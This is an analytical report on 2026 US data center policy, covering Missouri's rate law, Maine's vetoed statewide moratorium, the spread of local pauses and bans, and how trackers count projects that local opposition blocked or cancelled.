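Senate Bill 4 told the Public Service Commission, which regulates investor-owned utilities, to adopt rates that make large-load customers pay their share. Other customers must not pay any "unjust or unreasonable" cost of serving them. The commission has approved such rates for Ameren Missouri and Evergy, two of the three electric companies it regulates. According to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Utility Tariffs for Large Load Customers in Missouri*, a large customer must:

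- take service for at least 12 years, with up to five more years to build up to full use
- post collateral worth two years of minimum monthly bills
- pay a minimum bill each month
- pay an exit fee if it leaves early

These terms protect other customers if a utility builds for a data center that later closes or uses less power than it promised. They don't protect those customers from every cost, so the governor's office overstates what the law does. Rob Dixon of Ameren told The Missouri Times, in *Missouri continues to finalize data center laws*, that the company does not charge other customers for connecting large data centers to the grid. But *Who's Paying for What with Data Centers?*, Frank's post for the free-market Show-Me Institute, quotes an Ameren manager who told St. Louis aldermen that all customers pay for new power plants, including any that large users require. Both statements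 can be true because connections and power plants are separate expenses.

The Missouri Coalition for the Environment's *Senate Bill 4 Explained* adds that the law lets electric companies charge customers for gas and nuclear plants before those plants produce any power. The coalition, which opposed the law, also warns that a company could avoid the large-user rules by splitting a project, such as into two 60 MW data centers on the same land. If the utility counted the centers separately, each would fall below both the law's original 100 MW threshold and the 75 MW threshold the commission later set.

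Kehoe's answer also does not address much of what HB 3362 would have added. The bill's separate electricity rates would have applied to cities and cooperatives, whose rates the commission does not set, and its permits would have dealt with water. Wellenkamp and Costlow said they were building on Senate Bill 4. Still, the 2025 law makes it hard to say that Missouri's legislature had ignored the subject. Some members thought they had dealt with the cost of electricity. Senator Mary Elizabeth Coleman, for example, said in the Missouri Senate's *Senators Mary Elizabeth Coleman and Ben Brown Comment on Pacific Data Center* (2026) that she had voted for the law so that data centers would pay their fair share.

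### Wisconsin, Georgia and South Dakota

Wisconsin came closer to passing a law. AB-840, which Republican legislators wrote, would have kept the cost of serving data centers off household electricity bills. It would also have required closed-loop cooling, annual reports on water use, and a bond to pay for restoring the site if a large data center closed. The Assembly passed it 53–44, and a Senate committee approved it 3–2. The Senate then adjourned without a floor vote.

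*The Data Center Reckoning Is Coming to Your State*, an article by Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advises developers, attributes AB-840's failure to a clause requiring large data centers to have renewable energy on site. The firm says the clause united environmentalists, utilities, labor and the data center industry against the bill. Environmentalists may have found the clause too weak, since the firm advises future sponsors to address clean energy "more credibly". If so, a compromise would have been difficult, because strengthening the clause would have given the industry more reason to object.

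A second Wisconsin bill, AB-1036, also failed, and that clause cannot explain why. The bill would have barred local governments and developers from signing agreements that hid data center projects from the public, with an exception for trade secrets. A Senate committee approved its companion bill 4–1, with votes from both parties, but the session again ended before a floor vote. Of the failures here, this one best fits the idea of lag. Two other bills, a moratorium and a Democratic proposal to tie tax exemptions to renewable energy and labor standards, did not advance in the Republican-controlled legislature.

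Most proposals for statewide moratoriums made less progress. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reports that legislators had introduced one in at least 11 states that session, according to Good Jobs First, a group that monitors development subsidies. Georgia's stalled before the session ended in April, possibly because the legislature ran out of time. In South Dakota, the Senate State Affairs Committee considered a moratorium bill and tabled it after it failed to pass.

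### Maine passes a moratorium and loses it

Maine's legislature did pass a moratorium. LD 307 began in January 2025 as a concept draft, which had a title but no details yet, and legislators carried it over into 2026. The final measure took its main terms from the Maine House of Representatives' *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*. It would have barred municipalities and state agencies from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. It would also have created a council to study data centers' effects on electricity rates, the grid and the environment and report by February 2027, in time for the next legislature to write permanent rules.

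The main votes appear in LegiScan's *ME LD307*, which reproduces the legislature's own record:

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Question | Yes–No |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | House | Accept the committee's version | 80–62 |
| April 6 | House | Add House Amendment A | 29–115 |
| April 8 | Senate | Accept the committee's version | 21–14 |
| April 14 | House | Final passage | 79–62 |
| April 14 | Senate | Final passage | 21–13 |
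| April 29 | House | Override the veto | 72–65 |

Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's data center moratorium bill on April 24. In her veto message, she called a moratorium "appropriate" because of what large data centers had done to electricity rates and the environment in other states (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). But she objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million project in Jay, where a paper mill had closed in 2023. She forecast that the project would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and wrote that she "would have signed this bill" if it had included the exemption.

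The Sun Journal reported that legislators voted down an exemption for Jay even though Mills had said she supported one. This was almost certainly the amendment that lost 29–115, since the record lists no other failed House amendment. The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 735* (2026) shows that Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, and Billy Bob Faulkingham, who later argued against the moratorium, both voted no. Supporters may have wanted a rule without exceptions, and opponents had no reason to make the bill easier for Mills to sign.

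Sachs disputed the case for Jay, saying that some of the permits belonged to an earlier project, that nobody had given legislators proof of its low water and energy use, and that town officials had learned of the data center only after she introduced her bill. Mills, however, had written that Jay had worked on the redevelopment for two years. By April, the town's leaders wanted the project. The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle* reports that the town's select board and three county commissioners all asked Mills to veto the bill.

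The attempt to override the veto of LD 307 failed in the House, 72–65, and the Senate never voted on it. Kail's *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban* (Bangor Daily News) also reports a Senate vote of 20–11, but that vote was on the veto of a bill to seal some criminal records. Preti Flaherty's *Legislature Finally Adjourns Sine Die* (2026), a law firm's account of the day, explains that an override begins in the sponsor's chamber, which for LD 307 was the House. The legislature's record also marks LD 307 as dead immediately after the House vote.

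Maine requires two-thirds of the members present to override a veto, and the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026) lists the requirement as 92 votes. Supporters were 20 votes short. They would still have lost if all 13 absent members had voted yes, because the requirement would then have risen to 100. Common Dreams reported that the House needed 101 votes, which is two-thirds of all 151 seats.

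Mills acted on data centers in other ways. The day before the veto, she signed LD 713, which excludes them from some tax incentive programs (Route Fifty, *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban*, 2026). On the day of the override vote, she created a 15-member advisory council by executive order (Budion, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*, 2026), so Maine kept the study but not the pause.

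### What stopped the bills

Short sessions were an obstacle, but leaders could get a bill through quickly when they wanted to. LD 307 went from its first House vote to final passage in 19 days. Missouri's HB 3362 stayed in committee during a session in which the legislature passed 100 other bills. Lack of time is a stronger explanation for bills that had wide support but got no floor vote, such as Wisconsin's limits on secrecy agreements. Even then, leaders chose which bills to take up before adjourning.

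Lobbying is harder to assess because much of it happens in private. Husch Blackwell says that industry lobbying removed limits on nondisclosure agreements from consideration in Florida. The firm represents the industry, so it has no obvious reason to invent this. In Maine, Representative Daniel Ankeles blamed the outcome on the "friendly corporate lobbying crew" in the hallways, and the state chamber of commerce opposed what it called a "blanket moratorium", according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. But Mills gave a specific reason for the veto, and she had publicly asked for the Jay exemption before the bill passed. Missouri's utilities had supported Senate Bill 4 in 2025, but it is unclear whether they helped stop HB 3362, since almost nobody testified against it.

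State officials also had reasons to want the industry. Wisconsin had used a tax exemption to attract data centers, and Missouri promoted itself as a place to build them. An official who has offered incentives to developers may hesitate to impose new costs on them. Tight budgets add to this pressure. Murray, who wanted stricter rules, said Missouri needed more revenue and might need the taxes data centers would pay. This does not show that incentives caused any particular bill to fail, and in Maine, the governor who protected the Jay project also cut back some incentives.

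A governor can influence a bill without vetoing it. Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer said she opposed any effort to block data center development, so legislators had less reason to spend time on a moratorium. By contrast, New York's governor later paused some permits by executive order.

### Testing the idea of lag

State legislatures were more active than these failures suggest. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026), an August 2026 analysis for Tech Policy Press, compares 473 newer bills with 308 that Bernard had reviewed a year earlier. Bernard tracks data center legislation for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group. About 54 of the newer bills (11%) would have created or increased incentives, compared with about 98 (32%) in the earlier set. Almost 90% of the newer bills were meant to address or investigate problems that data centers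 cause, or were at least less favorable to data centers.

This change in proposed bills may overstate the change in policy. Most states already offered incentives, so fewer needed a new bill to create one, and existing tax breaks usually continue until a legislature repeals or limits them. Some of the newer incentives also had environmental aims, such as capturing waste heat. The two sets of bills also cover different periods. The earlier set spans several years, and the newer one includes a few congressional bills and some state bills from early 2025.

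By Bernard's count, states had enacted or adopted 47 of the bills and resolutions by the end of July 2026, about one in ten. Of these, 16 imposed new regulations on data centers, nine reduced existing incentives, and 12 involved collecting data or ordering a study. Only two increased incentives, and both dated from April 2025. Congress had enacted none. Missouri passed nothing in 2026, but some other states did. Bernard doubts, however, that modest regulations and smaller tax breaks will do much to slow construction.

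Comparing states with localities can also make councils look faster than they are. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reported in July that at least 15 states had considered pauses and at least 100 localities had approved them. The United States has tens of thousands of counties, cities and townships, so 100 is a very small share. A council can adopt a pause in one evening, and most councils may never have to consider a data center.

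Even where a legislature was slow, a town may have refused a project for other reasons. But some residents did turn to local officials because they felt the state had not protected them. Elisabeth Alley-Bennett of Franklin County, Missouri, wrote to the House committee, "We are so unprotected". After the veto in Maine, Sachs said it was now up to "individual communities to regulate or force transparency into the process".

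But under HB 3362, councils would still have had to vote on rezoning for data centers, though with better information about water and power. The bill set no limits on noise, light or secrecy agreements, all of which had angered Missouri residents. Sylvia Kueny, an engineer who testified for the bill, considered it a good first step but still wanted rules on sound and heat. Wellenkamp fully supported the ban in St. Charles, though his bill would have let other towns accept data centers. Peculiar and St. Charles had also acted before the 2026 session began.

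A better explanation for local bans and pauses starts with local power over land use, which brings proposals before councils. Organized residents then give council members a reason to refuse. When a state doesn't act, councils can still approve or refuse a project. After LD 307 failed in Maine, the town of Jay could continue with a project its leaders wanted, and other towns remained free to adopt their own moratoriums.

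Some legislatures tried to act and failed, while others chose not to act. Wisconsin's two chambers failed to agree, as the Senate never voted on rules the Assembly had passed. Maine's legislature agreed on a bill, but the governor stopped it. Missouri is harder to classify. Its legislature set rules on electricity rates in 2025, but a year later the speaker chose to leave the rest to towns while Governor Kehoe courted developers. At an electricity summit in October 2026, Kehoe said that speed was key as Missouri competed for data center projects (Grumke 2026, *Missouri politicians and utility executives discuss data centers, future of power*).

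By December, Kehoe wanted the legislature to do more, and his priorities for 2027 included "creating data center standards" (Jackson and Kraske, *Missouri lawmakers may try to regulate AI, data centers and Flock cameras*, 2026). Legislators began filing bills for that session on December 1, with the state facing a budget gap of nearly $3 billion (KBIA, *Missouri governor seeks grocery, income tax cuts*, 2026). State standards could add to towns' own protections, or they could limit what towns may demand.

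## The patchwork of local pauses and bans in 2026

Local pauses spread well beyond Missouri in early 2026, while bills for statewide moratoriums stalled. In March, MultiState, which tracks state legislation, found that none of 14 such bills had passed its first chamber.

By June 9, when TechRadar published *Americans are increasingly opposing data centers*, legislators had proposed pauses on data centers in at least 18 states, but no state had one in force. Bills had failed in six states, and Maine's governor had vetoed one. TechRadar listed seven more states as still considering bills, including Georgia, although the bill there had stalled before the session ended in April.

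Local measures had done much better. Using data from the US Data Center Moratorium Tracker, TechRadar counted 40 county bans or restrictions, 31 of them active, and 35 city ones, 28 of them active. The active share is only a rough measure of success, because some inactive measures may have expired and the tracker leaves out councils that never considered a moratorium. The tracker belongs to Interconnected Capital, a technology hedge fund, according to Miami Herald's *Map Shows Where Data Center Bans Could Strike Next*.

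TechRadar argued that residents can reach a council member more easily than a state legislator, and that interest groups probably lack the resources to influence so many councils. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, also noted that the industry finds it hard to lobby hundreds of local governments. This explanation fits St. Charles better than Festus, where the developer reached officials before most residents did.

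### How many places have acted

Local moratoriums on data centers are recent. *Moratorium Nation*, a dataset of 222 local moratoriums through April 2026, also covers solar, wind and battery projects. It shows a handful of pauses on cryptocurrency mining in Washington State in 2018 and very few moratoriums of any kind until 2023. It then shows a sharp rise in 2025 and early 2026, as data center proposals reached places with no zoning rules for them. Georgia's local governments acted early, with eight cities and counties adopting moratoriums between March and October 2025, according to GPB's *Wave of data center ordinances sweep through Ga. counties* (2025). By August 2026, almost 40 had approved one, according to a Georgia Tech tracker cited in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

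On August 5, 2026, Aton reported that at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction. Most of these measures were temporary, giving officials time to write development standards.

TechRadar's total of 75 measures was almost certainly too low. Three weeks later, Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, most from 2026. Stan (2026), in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*, cited two higher counts from early August. The Information counted more than 500 jurisdictions that had banned or restricted new data centers, and Heatmap News counted more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states, nearly 190 passed since June 1.

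These totals differ mainly because they count different things. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, used a list of nearly 700 local measures from FracTracker Alliance, which maps energy and data center development. The list includes zoning updates, and 16% of its measures were not yet law. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, counted 632 jurisdictions for GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings. Only 295 of them had adopted or extended a moratorium, while the others were at earlier stages or had not gone through with one.

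The most useful late count comes from Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), which reported on October 7 that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban. This counts places instead of laws and leaves out ordinary zoning changes, so it does not mean that the number had fallen since August. Given GatherGov's lower figure, a cautious estimate for early fall is between 300 and 500 places. Councils were still adding to the total, and CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 measures passed or proposed in California since June.

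Tilton found that only 25% of the measures on the FracTracker list were in rural areas, although two-thirds of planned data centers are. One reason may be that metropolitan areas have hosted data centers for decades, while many rural counties are seeing their first proposals. Tilton also mentions the lack of local news in some rural areas and the secrecy around projects, which make it harder for residents to organize.

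### What the rules cover

Counting local measures gives a four-month pause the same weight as a permanent ban. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* calls moratoriums "a blunt policy instrument" but argues that they have different goals and sorts them into three types. The terms of moratoriums also vary widely, including how they define a data center.

Groton, Connecticut, paused any data center larger than 5,000 square feet. Palm Beach County, Florida, paused only large AI data centers, according to Dorsainvil (2026), in *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*. Marysville, Kansas, defined data centers broadly to include cloud, AI and cryptocurrency facilities but not ordinary server rooms, as Urbano (2026) reported in Strisker's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing*. A low threshold may stop a small facility that nobody objects to, while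 a high one may tempt a developer to divide a campus into smaller projects, the same weakness critics saw in Missouri's rules for large power users.

The effect of a pause also depends on which approvals and which land it covers. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, stopped accepting rezoning and building-permit applications for data centers, including expansions of existing ones. If Edmond had paused only rezonings, a developer with suitably zoned land could still have built by right. The pause in Cobb County, Georgia, applies to new permit applications in unincorporated areas (*Georgia Moratoria*), so it does not cover land inside the county's cities.

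In early 2026, pauses typically ran from 45 days to a year, according to Morton (2026) in *The Rack Report*, a newsletter from the law firm Perkins Coie. Some later ones were much longer. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. Pima County, Arizona, narrowly approved a shorter pause of 120 days (Cree, *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*).

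Many pauses exempt projects already under way. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day moratorium in June that does not affect existing projects. Statesville, also in North Carolina, exempted a Compass data center near Interstate 40, and Lima, Ohio, exempted one that Google was building. Such exemptions are prudent because state law often protects projects that have already started. However, a pause with an exemption may not affect the project that led residents to ask for it.

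Ten measures outside Missouri, New York and California illustrate the range. Urbano describes those in Foley, McDonald, Lima and Woodford County.

| Place | Length | Coverage and circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Pima County, Arizona | 120 days | Data center projects; public health concerns and zoning revisions |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 150 days | New data centers only; worries about electricity and water prices |
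| Foley, Alabama | Six months | Also covers cryptocurrency mining and server farms; no applications filed |
| Palm Beach County, Florida | One year | Large AI data centers; time to research and draft rules |
| McDonald, Ohio | One year | Emergency measure, passed a day after a developer presented plans |
| Lima, Ohio | 18 months | New data centers; Google's project exempt |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months | New construction; time for land-use and environmental rules |
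| Independence County, Arkansas | Through 2031 | Limited local water supply; no specific proposal |
| Groton, Connecticut | One year, then a ban | Above 5,000 square feet during the pause, above 12,500 under the ban |
| Woodford County, Kentucky | Permanent | All data center construction; passed with limits on landfills and large battery storage |

Permanent bans are much rarer than pauses. In the summer of 2026, the National League of Cities, which represents city governments, began a tracker that listed 76 places where officials had at least attempted a moratorium or ban. Route Fifty reported that only three had enacted a permanent ban: St. Charles, Missouri; Monterey Park, California; and Marshall County, Indiana. The list is far from complete, and Woodford County's ban came later, but the proportion fits Aton's account.

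Proposed pauses failed in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Gardner, Kansas. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners twice declined to pause applications after people questioned whether the county had the legal authority to do so. Texas counties generally cannot zone land, so the commissioners had fewer alternatives than a county board in Georgia or Maryland.

### Places with and without a proposal

Some councils adopt a pause to stop a particular project. In September 2026, the developer Oppidan presented plans to McDonald, Ohio, for eight to 12 data center buildings on the site of a former steel mill. The village council passed a moratorium 5–0 the next day. Morton attributes clusters of township pauses in Michigan and Kansas to specific projects that had upset residents.

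Other councils have acted before receiving any proposals. Foley had received no applications when it adopted its pause, and neither had Woodburn, Oregon. Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to data center projects, saw this as a new phase in which developers could face restrictions before they had expressed interest in a place.

Some places fall between these two situations because they reacted to developments in neighboring communities. Superior, Wisconsin, paused data centers in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota. The town council in Harpersville, Alabama, acted because developers had approached surrounding communities. Manatee County, Florida, adopted a 12-month pause after neighboring DeSoto County approved a controversial project.

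A council has more freedom if it acts before a developer proposes a data center. No developer has spent money in reliance on the old rules, and officials can discuss noise or water without appearing to judge one company. The vote is also easier because nobody loses a promised tax payment or construction job. A moratorium passed with no project pending may therefore be a poor guide to how the same council would respond to a billion-dollar offer. It also blocks nothing when it passes. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* suggests that many of the measures in the national counts were of this kind or exempted projects already under way.

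The case of Warren, Maine, supports the idea that towns act because legislatures lag. State representative Bill Pluecker, who represents the town, said Warren proposed a moratorium in May because Governor Janet Mills had vetoed the statewide one. Mills had wanted to protect the Jay data center, but according to The Real News Network's *In a divided country, U.S. residents agree on one thing*, the company behind it pulled out after the veto.

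After Governor Greg Abbott ordered audits of data centers' power demand and a pause on new grid connections, the council in Jefferson, Texas, responded with a resolution opposing data centers.

More often, officials described gaps in their own ordinances, which a state law on electricity rates or water permits would not have filled. GPB found that Georgia commissioners were worried about water and energy and did not know how to fit data centers into codes that had never mentioned them. "People just don't understand (data centers), yet," said James Jenkins, a commissioner in Pike County. Commissioners in Kootenai County, Idaho, passed an emergency moratorium to address gaps in local zoning and permitting.

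### What happens when a pause ends

If a moratorium expires and the council has done nothing, the old zoning code applies again and developers can file applications under it. Councils usually try to avoid this by passing a ban, rewriting the code or extending the pause.

Groton's pause led to a permanent ban with a higher size threshold, 12,500 square feet. The ban doesn't cover a 10,000-square-foot data center, which the pause would have stopped. Officials may have first stopped nearly everything and then decided which facilities they could accept. The ban still rules out any hyperscale campus, since even one hyperscale building usually covers far more than 12,500 square feet.

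A pause can quickly become a ban. Monterey Park began with a 45-day pause to study land use, and 86% of voters later approved a ban.

Some local governments have restricted data centers by rewriting their zoning codes. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* lists counties, including Loudoun and Fairfax in Virginia, that ended by-right development of data centers and now require special permits. Applicants there may have to provide site assessments and noise studies and go through public hearings. Other places, such as Warrenton, Virginia, and Big Rapids Township, Michigan, removed data centers from their lists of permitted uses. This effectively bans them in the affected areas, though a later council could add them back.

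North Little Rock, Arkansas, still allows data center campuses, but its new rules confine them to one type of industrial zone, require a conditional use permit, and make the developer prove that the project will not strain local electric and water utilities. Developers may prefer such rules to a series of pauses because the rules specify what an application must contain.

Several local governments have extended their pauses. The Baltimore County Council in Maryland extended its moratorium by a year on September 22, as Bansil (2026) reported in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*. Edmond's council voted 5–0 on November 9 to continue its pause until June 30, 2027, saying that the city needed more time to assess possible regulations and land-use issues. A small planning staff may need an extension to write technical rules, but a council that keeps extending a pause has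 in practice adopted a ban without voting on one.

### The case for pausing

The AI Now Institute supports pauses because construction has moved faster than local rules. It says a moratorium gives residents and officials a fixed period to adopt stronger protections, and it recommends at least 180 days to allow time to notify and involve residents. It cites Coweta County, Georgia, which chose 180 days, and Prince George's County, Maryland, which paused new data centers for six months in September 2025. By this standard, the 120-day pauses in Pima County and Woodburn are too short.

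Local Progress, whose guidance for local officials draws on AI Now's toolkit, recommends that a moratorium last at least a year. Its *Data Centers Local Powers* (2026) also gives the main limit of this approach: "A moratorium is a means to buy time." If officials write no rules during that time, the pause delays the developer by some months without giving the town any permanent benefit.

There is plenty for them to do. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, drew on 17 guides from governments, researchers and advocacy groups. Their suggestions include:

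- ending by-right approval and confining data centers to industrial zones, with setbacks from homes
- banning nondisclosure agreements and requiring developers to name the final user
- asking the utility to confirm in writing that it has enough capacity
- limiting how constant a noise is as well as how loud
- collecting money in advance to restore the site if the data center closes
- setting penalties that rise with repeated violations, up to loss of the permit

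Jackson and Bernard warn that fines alone may not work, because a small fine means little to a company worth billions. They suggest that officials consider shutting off water or revoking the building's certificate of occupancy. They also mention a guide from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, that helps officials recognize when an application is for an undisclosed data center. Warning signs include a vague description such as "technology park", a very large parcel and unusually high demand for power or water.

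Much of this work requires engineers and lawyers, whom a town of a few thousand people may not employ. An advocate told The Real News Network that the stronger moratoriums last longer and require detailed studies, and that officials who rush those studies will get the policy wrong. Still, a council could ban nondisclosure agreements in an evening. Eugene, Oregon, has barred city employees from signing them for data centers.

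The Georgetown Climate Center suggests that more transparency and earlier consultation by officials and the industry could address some concerns before anyone proposes a moratorium. The anger over secrecy in St. Charles supports this.

### Where refused projects go

A developer that one town rejects may build in another with weaker rules. If this happens often, local bans affect where data centers are built more than how many. AI Now considers this displacement the main weakness of local moratoriums, and one reason to seek statewide and national ones as well.

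The paper gives the example of a project that met opposition in Memphis and then, by the paper's account, moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affected the same people's air and water. It cites a January 2026 news story about a $20 billion data center that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to build in Mississippi.

The example shows that a company facing opposition in one city can expand just outside it, but not that a local ban moved a data center. xAI already had a data center in Memphis, so the Mississippi site may have been an expansion rather than a relocation. A Memphis moratorium could not have driven the project away, because the city did not adopt one until October 2026. Opposition may have influenced the company's choice of site, but so may land, power or Mississippi's tax incentives.

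CRG's move from St. Charles to Festus, which had no data center regulations when talks began there, is better evidence. The link is still uncertain, because CRG has not said whether the two projects were meant for the same user.

National patterns cannot show whether local bans push data centers into the countryside. Developers plan to build in different places from those with restrictions, as one would expect if bans were displacing projects. But the largest campuses need hundreds of acres and a great deal of power, so developers would probably look to rural land anyway. A proper test would follow individual projects after a refusal and record whether the same company built at a similar size nearby.

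Superior, Harpersville and Manatee County acted without waiting for that test, because of what was happening in neighboring communities. St. Charles County adopted a pause after the city of St. Charles did. As more neighbors follow, developers have fewer nearby places to build. Local Progress advises officials planning a pause to contact their counterparts in neighboring jurisdictions.

A statewide moratorium would keep developers from moving to another site in the same state, but not from moving across a state line. Tennessee could not have stopped a data center in Mississippi, and Wisconsin has no authority over Google's plans in Hermantown, Minnesota. AI Now recognizes this problem and argues for a national moratorium, which would need the support of Congress, which had enacted none of the data center bills Bernard reviewed.

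## How much construction local opposition has stopped

Opposition stopped 16 US data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally denied seven, developers withdrew five, and zoning bans stopped four. Local bans are probably not the most effective form of opposition. Many apply where nobody has proposed a data center, and opponents can also stop a project by persuading a council to refuse a rezoning or a developer to give up.

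Several research firms count the data center projects that local opposition has stopped or delayed, and they agree that the number has risen steeply since 2024. They disagree about the projects' number and value, partly because some firms count only canceled projects and others include delayed ones. Most of the projects were still proposals when they met opposition. By the fall of 2026, opponents had ended dozens of proposals, but data center construction in the United States was still growing.

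### Blocked and delayed projects

Many news reports rely on Data Center Watch, a research project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm. It publishes headline totals for free but sells the project-level data behind them, so readers who don't buy the full report cannot check which projects it counted.

The totals combine blocked projects with projects that opposition, a moratorium or a lawsuit has delayed. The first report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones over roughly two years to March 2025. Delays therefore made up nearly three-quarters of the total. Later headlines give only the combined figure.

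Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* puts the value of projects blocked or delayed in 2025 at $156 billion or more, counting only the 48 whose value was public. *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States* (Egan, 2026) reports that 20 projects worth about $98 billion were blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. That quarter accounted for more than 60% of the year's value, which shows how much a few very large proposals can change a total. The first report's $64 billion and the 2025 figure overlap by three months, so adding them would count some projects twice.

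Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, from January through March. The number of projects was 56% higher than in all of 2025 and their total value was 17% lower, though the report describes the quarter as roughly matching that year.

*Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (PYMNTS, June 2026) relies on these first-quarter figures, citing NBC News's coverage of them. PYMNTS did not count projects itself, so its article is not independent evidence that opposition had become a major obstacle.

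TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. The number of projects fell 40% from the first quarter, and their value fell about 48%. The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter, from 396 to 833, but rose only to 843 in the second.

Local governments were adopting pauses faster than ever that summer, which suggests that opposition was not fading. Pauses may discourage developers from proposing projects, and a count of blocked projects leaves out those that were never proposed. The first quarter's count may also have been unusually high.

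TechSpot adds that the 45 projects were more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The share of all proposals that meet serious opposition may be lower, because a group that looks for local conflict will probably notice a contested project sooner than one that a county approves with little objection.

Some reports also describe delayed projects as blocked. The headline *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) does this for the whole second-quarter total, although developers may still build some of those projects.

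### How one project can count twice

A delayed project may have several dates, while a blocked project usually has only the day a council refused it or the developer withdrew. In San Marcos, Texas, the planning commission refused a $1.5 billion data center in March 2025. In August, supporters on the city council fell short of the supermajority they needed to approve it. The developer then proposed stricter limits on water use, but the council refused the project again in February 2026.

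Those votes fell in three different quarters, so a tracker that lists every project in trouble during a quarter could count San Marcos three times rather than once. Data Center Watch's free summaries give only totals, so readers can't tell how much double counting they contain.

BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled* summarizes a Guardian commentary that put the total for the first half of 2026 at 120 projects and $200 billion. These totals add the two quarterly figures, so they are correct only if no project appears in both quarters. BriefTea also places the 120 projects "across 49 states", but 49 is the number of states with opposition groups. One of the commentary's two authors heads the Climate Emergency Fund, which has put half its money toward local groups fighting data centers.

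### Counting only cancellations

Heatmap Pro, a market intelligence service sold by the climate and energy publication Heatmap, has a narrower count. It includes a data center only if the developer canceled it after local opposition. Its staff track local disputes over data centers, clean energy and batteries by surveying public officials, regulatory filings and local news.

According to Heatmap Pro figures in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, developers canceled two projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, including 21 in the second half of 2025. The projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW of electricity. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports another record in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) puts that quarter's total at more than 20, almost as many as in all of 2025.

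| Period | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed | Heatmap Pro: canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 project | 2 projects |
| 2024 | 15 projects | 6 projects |
| 2025 | 48 projects, at least $156 billion | 25 projects |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75 projects, about $130 billion | More than 20 projects |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | No separate figure |
| Third quarter of 2026 | No figure | About $130 billion |

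The two trackers' counts for 2025 are closer when delayed projects are excluded. Miquel Vila, who leads the Data Center Watch research, told Egan that 31 of its 48 projects that year were canceled and 17 were delayed. Heatmap Pro found 25 cancellations. Neither list is complete. For 2023, Heatmap Pro lists two cancellations, while Data Center Watch lists only one project, whether canceled or delayed.

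Most planned data centers had not met organized opposition by the end of 2025. Heatmap Pro found 770 planned projects, and residents or activists were contesting at least 99 of them, or about 13%. Developers eventually canceled around 40% of the projects that faced sustained opposition. By October 2026, that share had risen to about half among projects that met local backlash that year.

### The third quarter of 2026

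Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported on October 6 that local opposition had led to the cancellation of at least $260 billion in planned investment since January. About half of that, $130 billion, was canceled in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. Heatmap's third-quarter figure roughly equals its figure for the first two quarters combined, which suggests that the drop in Data Center Watch's second-quarter total did not last.

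The count of 16 projects that McLaren reported comes from Relae, a climate solutions company formerly called Carbon Direct. Relae estimated that the 16 were worth $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure for the same three months. It found seven such projects in the same quarter of 2025.

Heatmap says its estimates, made from public records and financial information, are larger than others. It may have found more canceled projects than Relae, or assigned higher values to the same ones. Without a shared list of projects, it is hard to say which estimate is better. It is safest to conclude that opposition ended between $64 billion and $130 billion of announced investment in the quarter, and that either figure is high compared with earlier years.

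*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total for the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million. The correct figure is almost certainly $271 billion, since the third quarter alone accounts for $64 billion.

### What the dollar figures measure

These totals add up what developers said they would invest. They leave out some projects, because developers disclose a planned investment for only about 60% of data center projects, according to Heatmap. Developers are least likely to disclose one at an early stage, when opposition is also most likely to stop a project. Heatmap therefore considers its own total an undercount.

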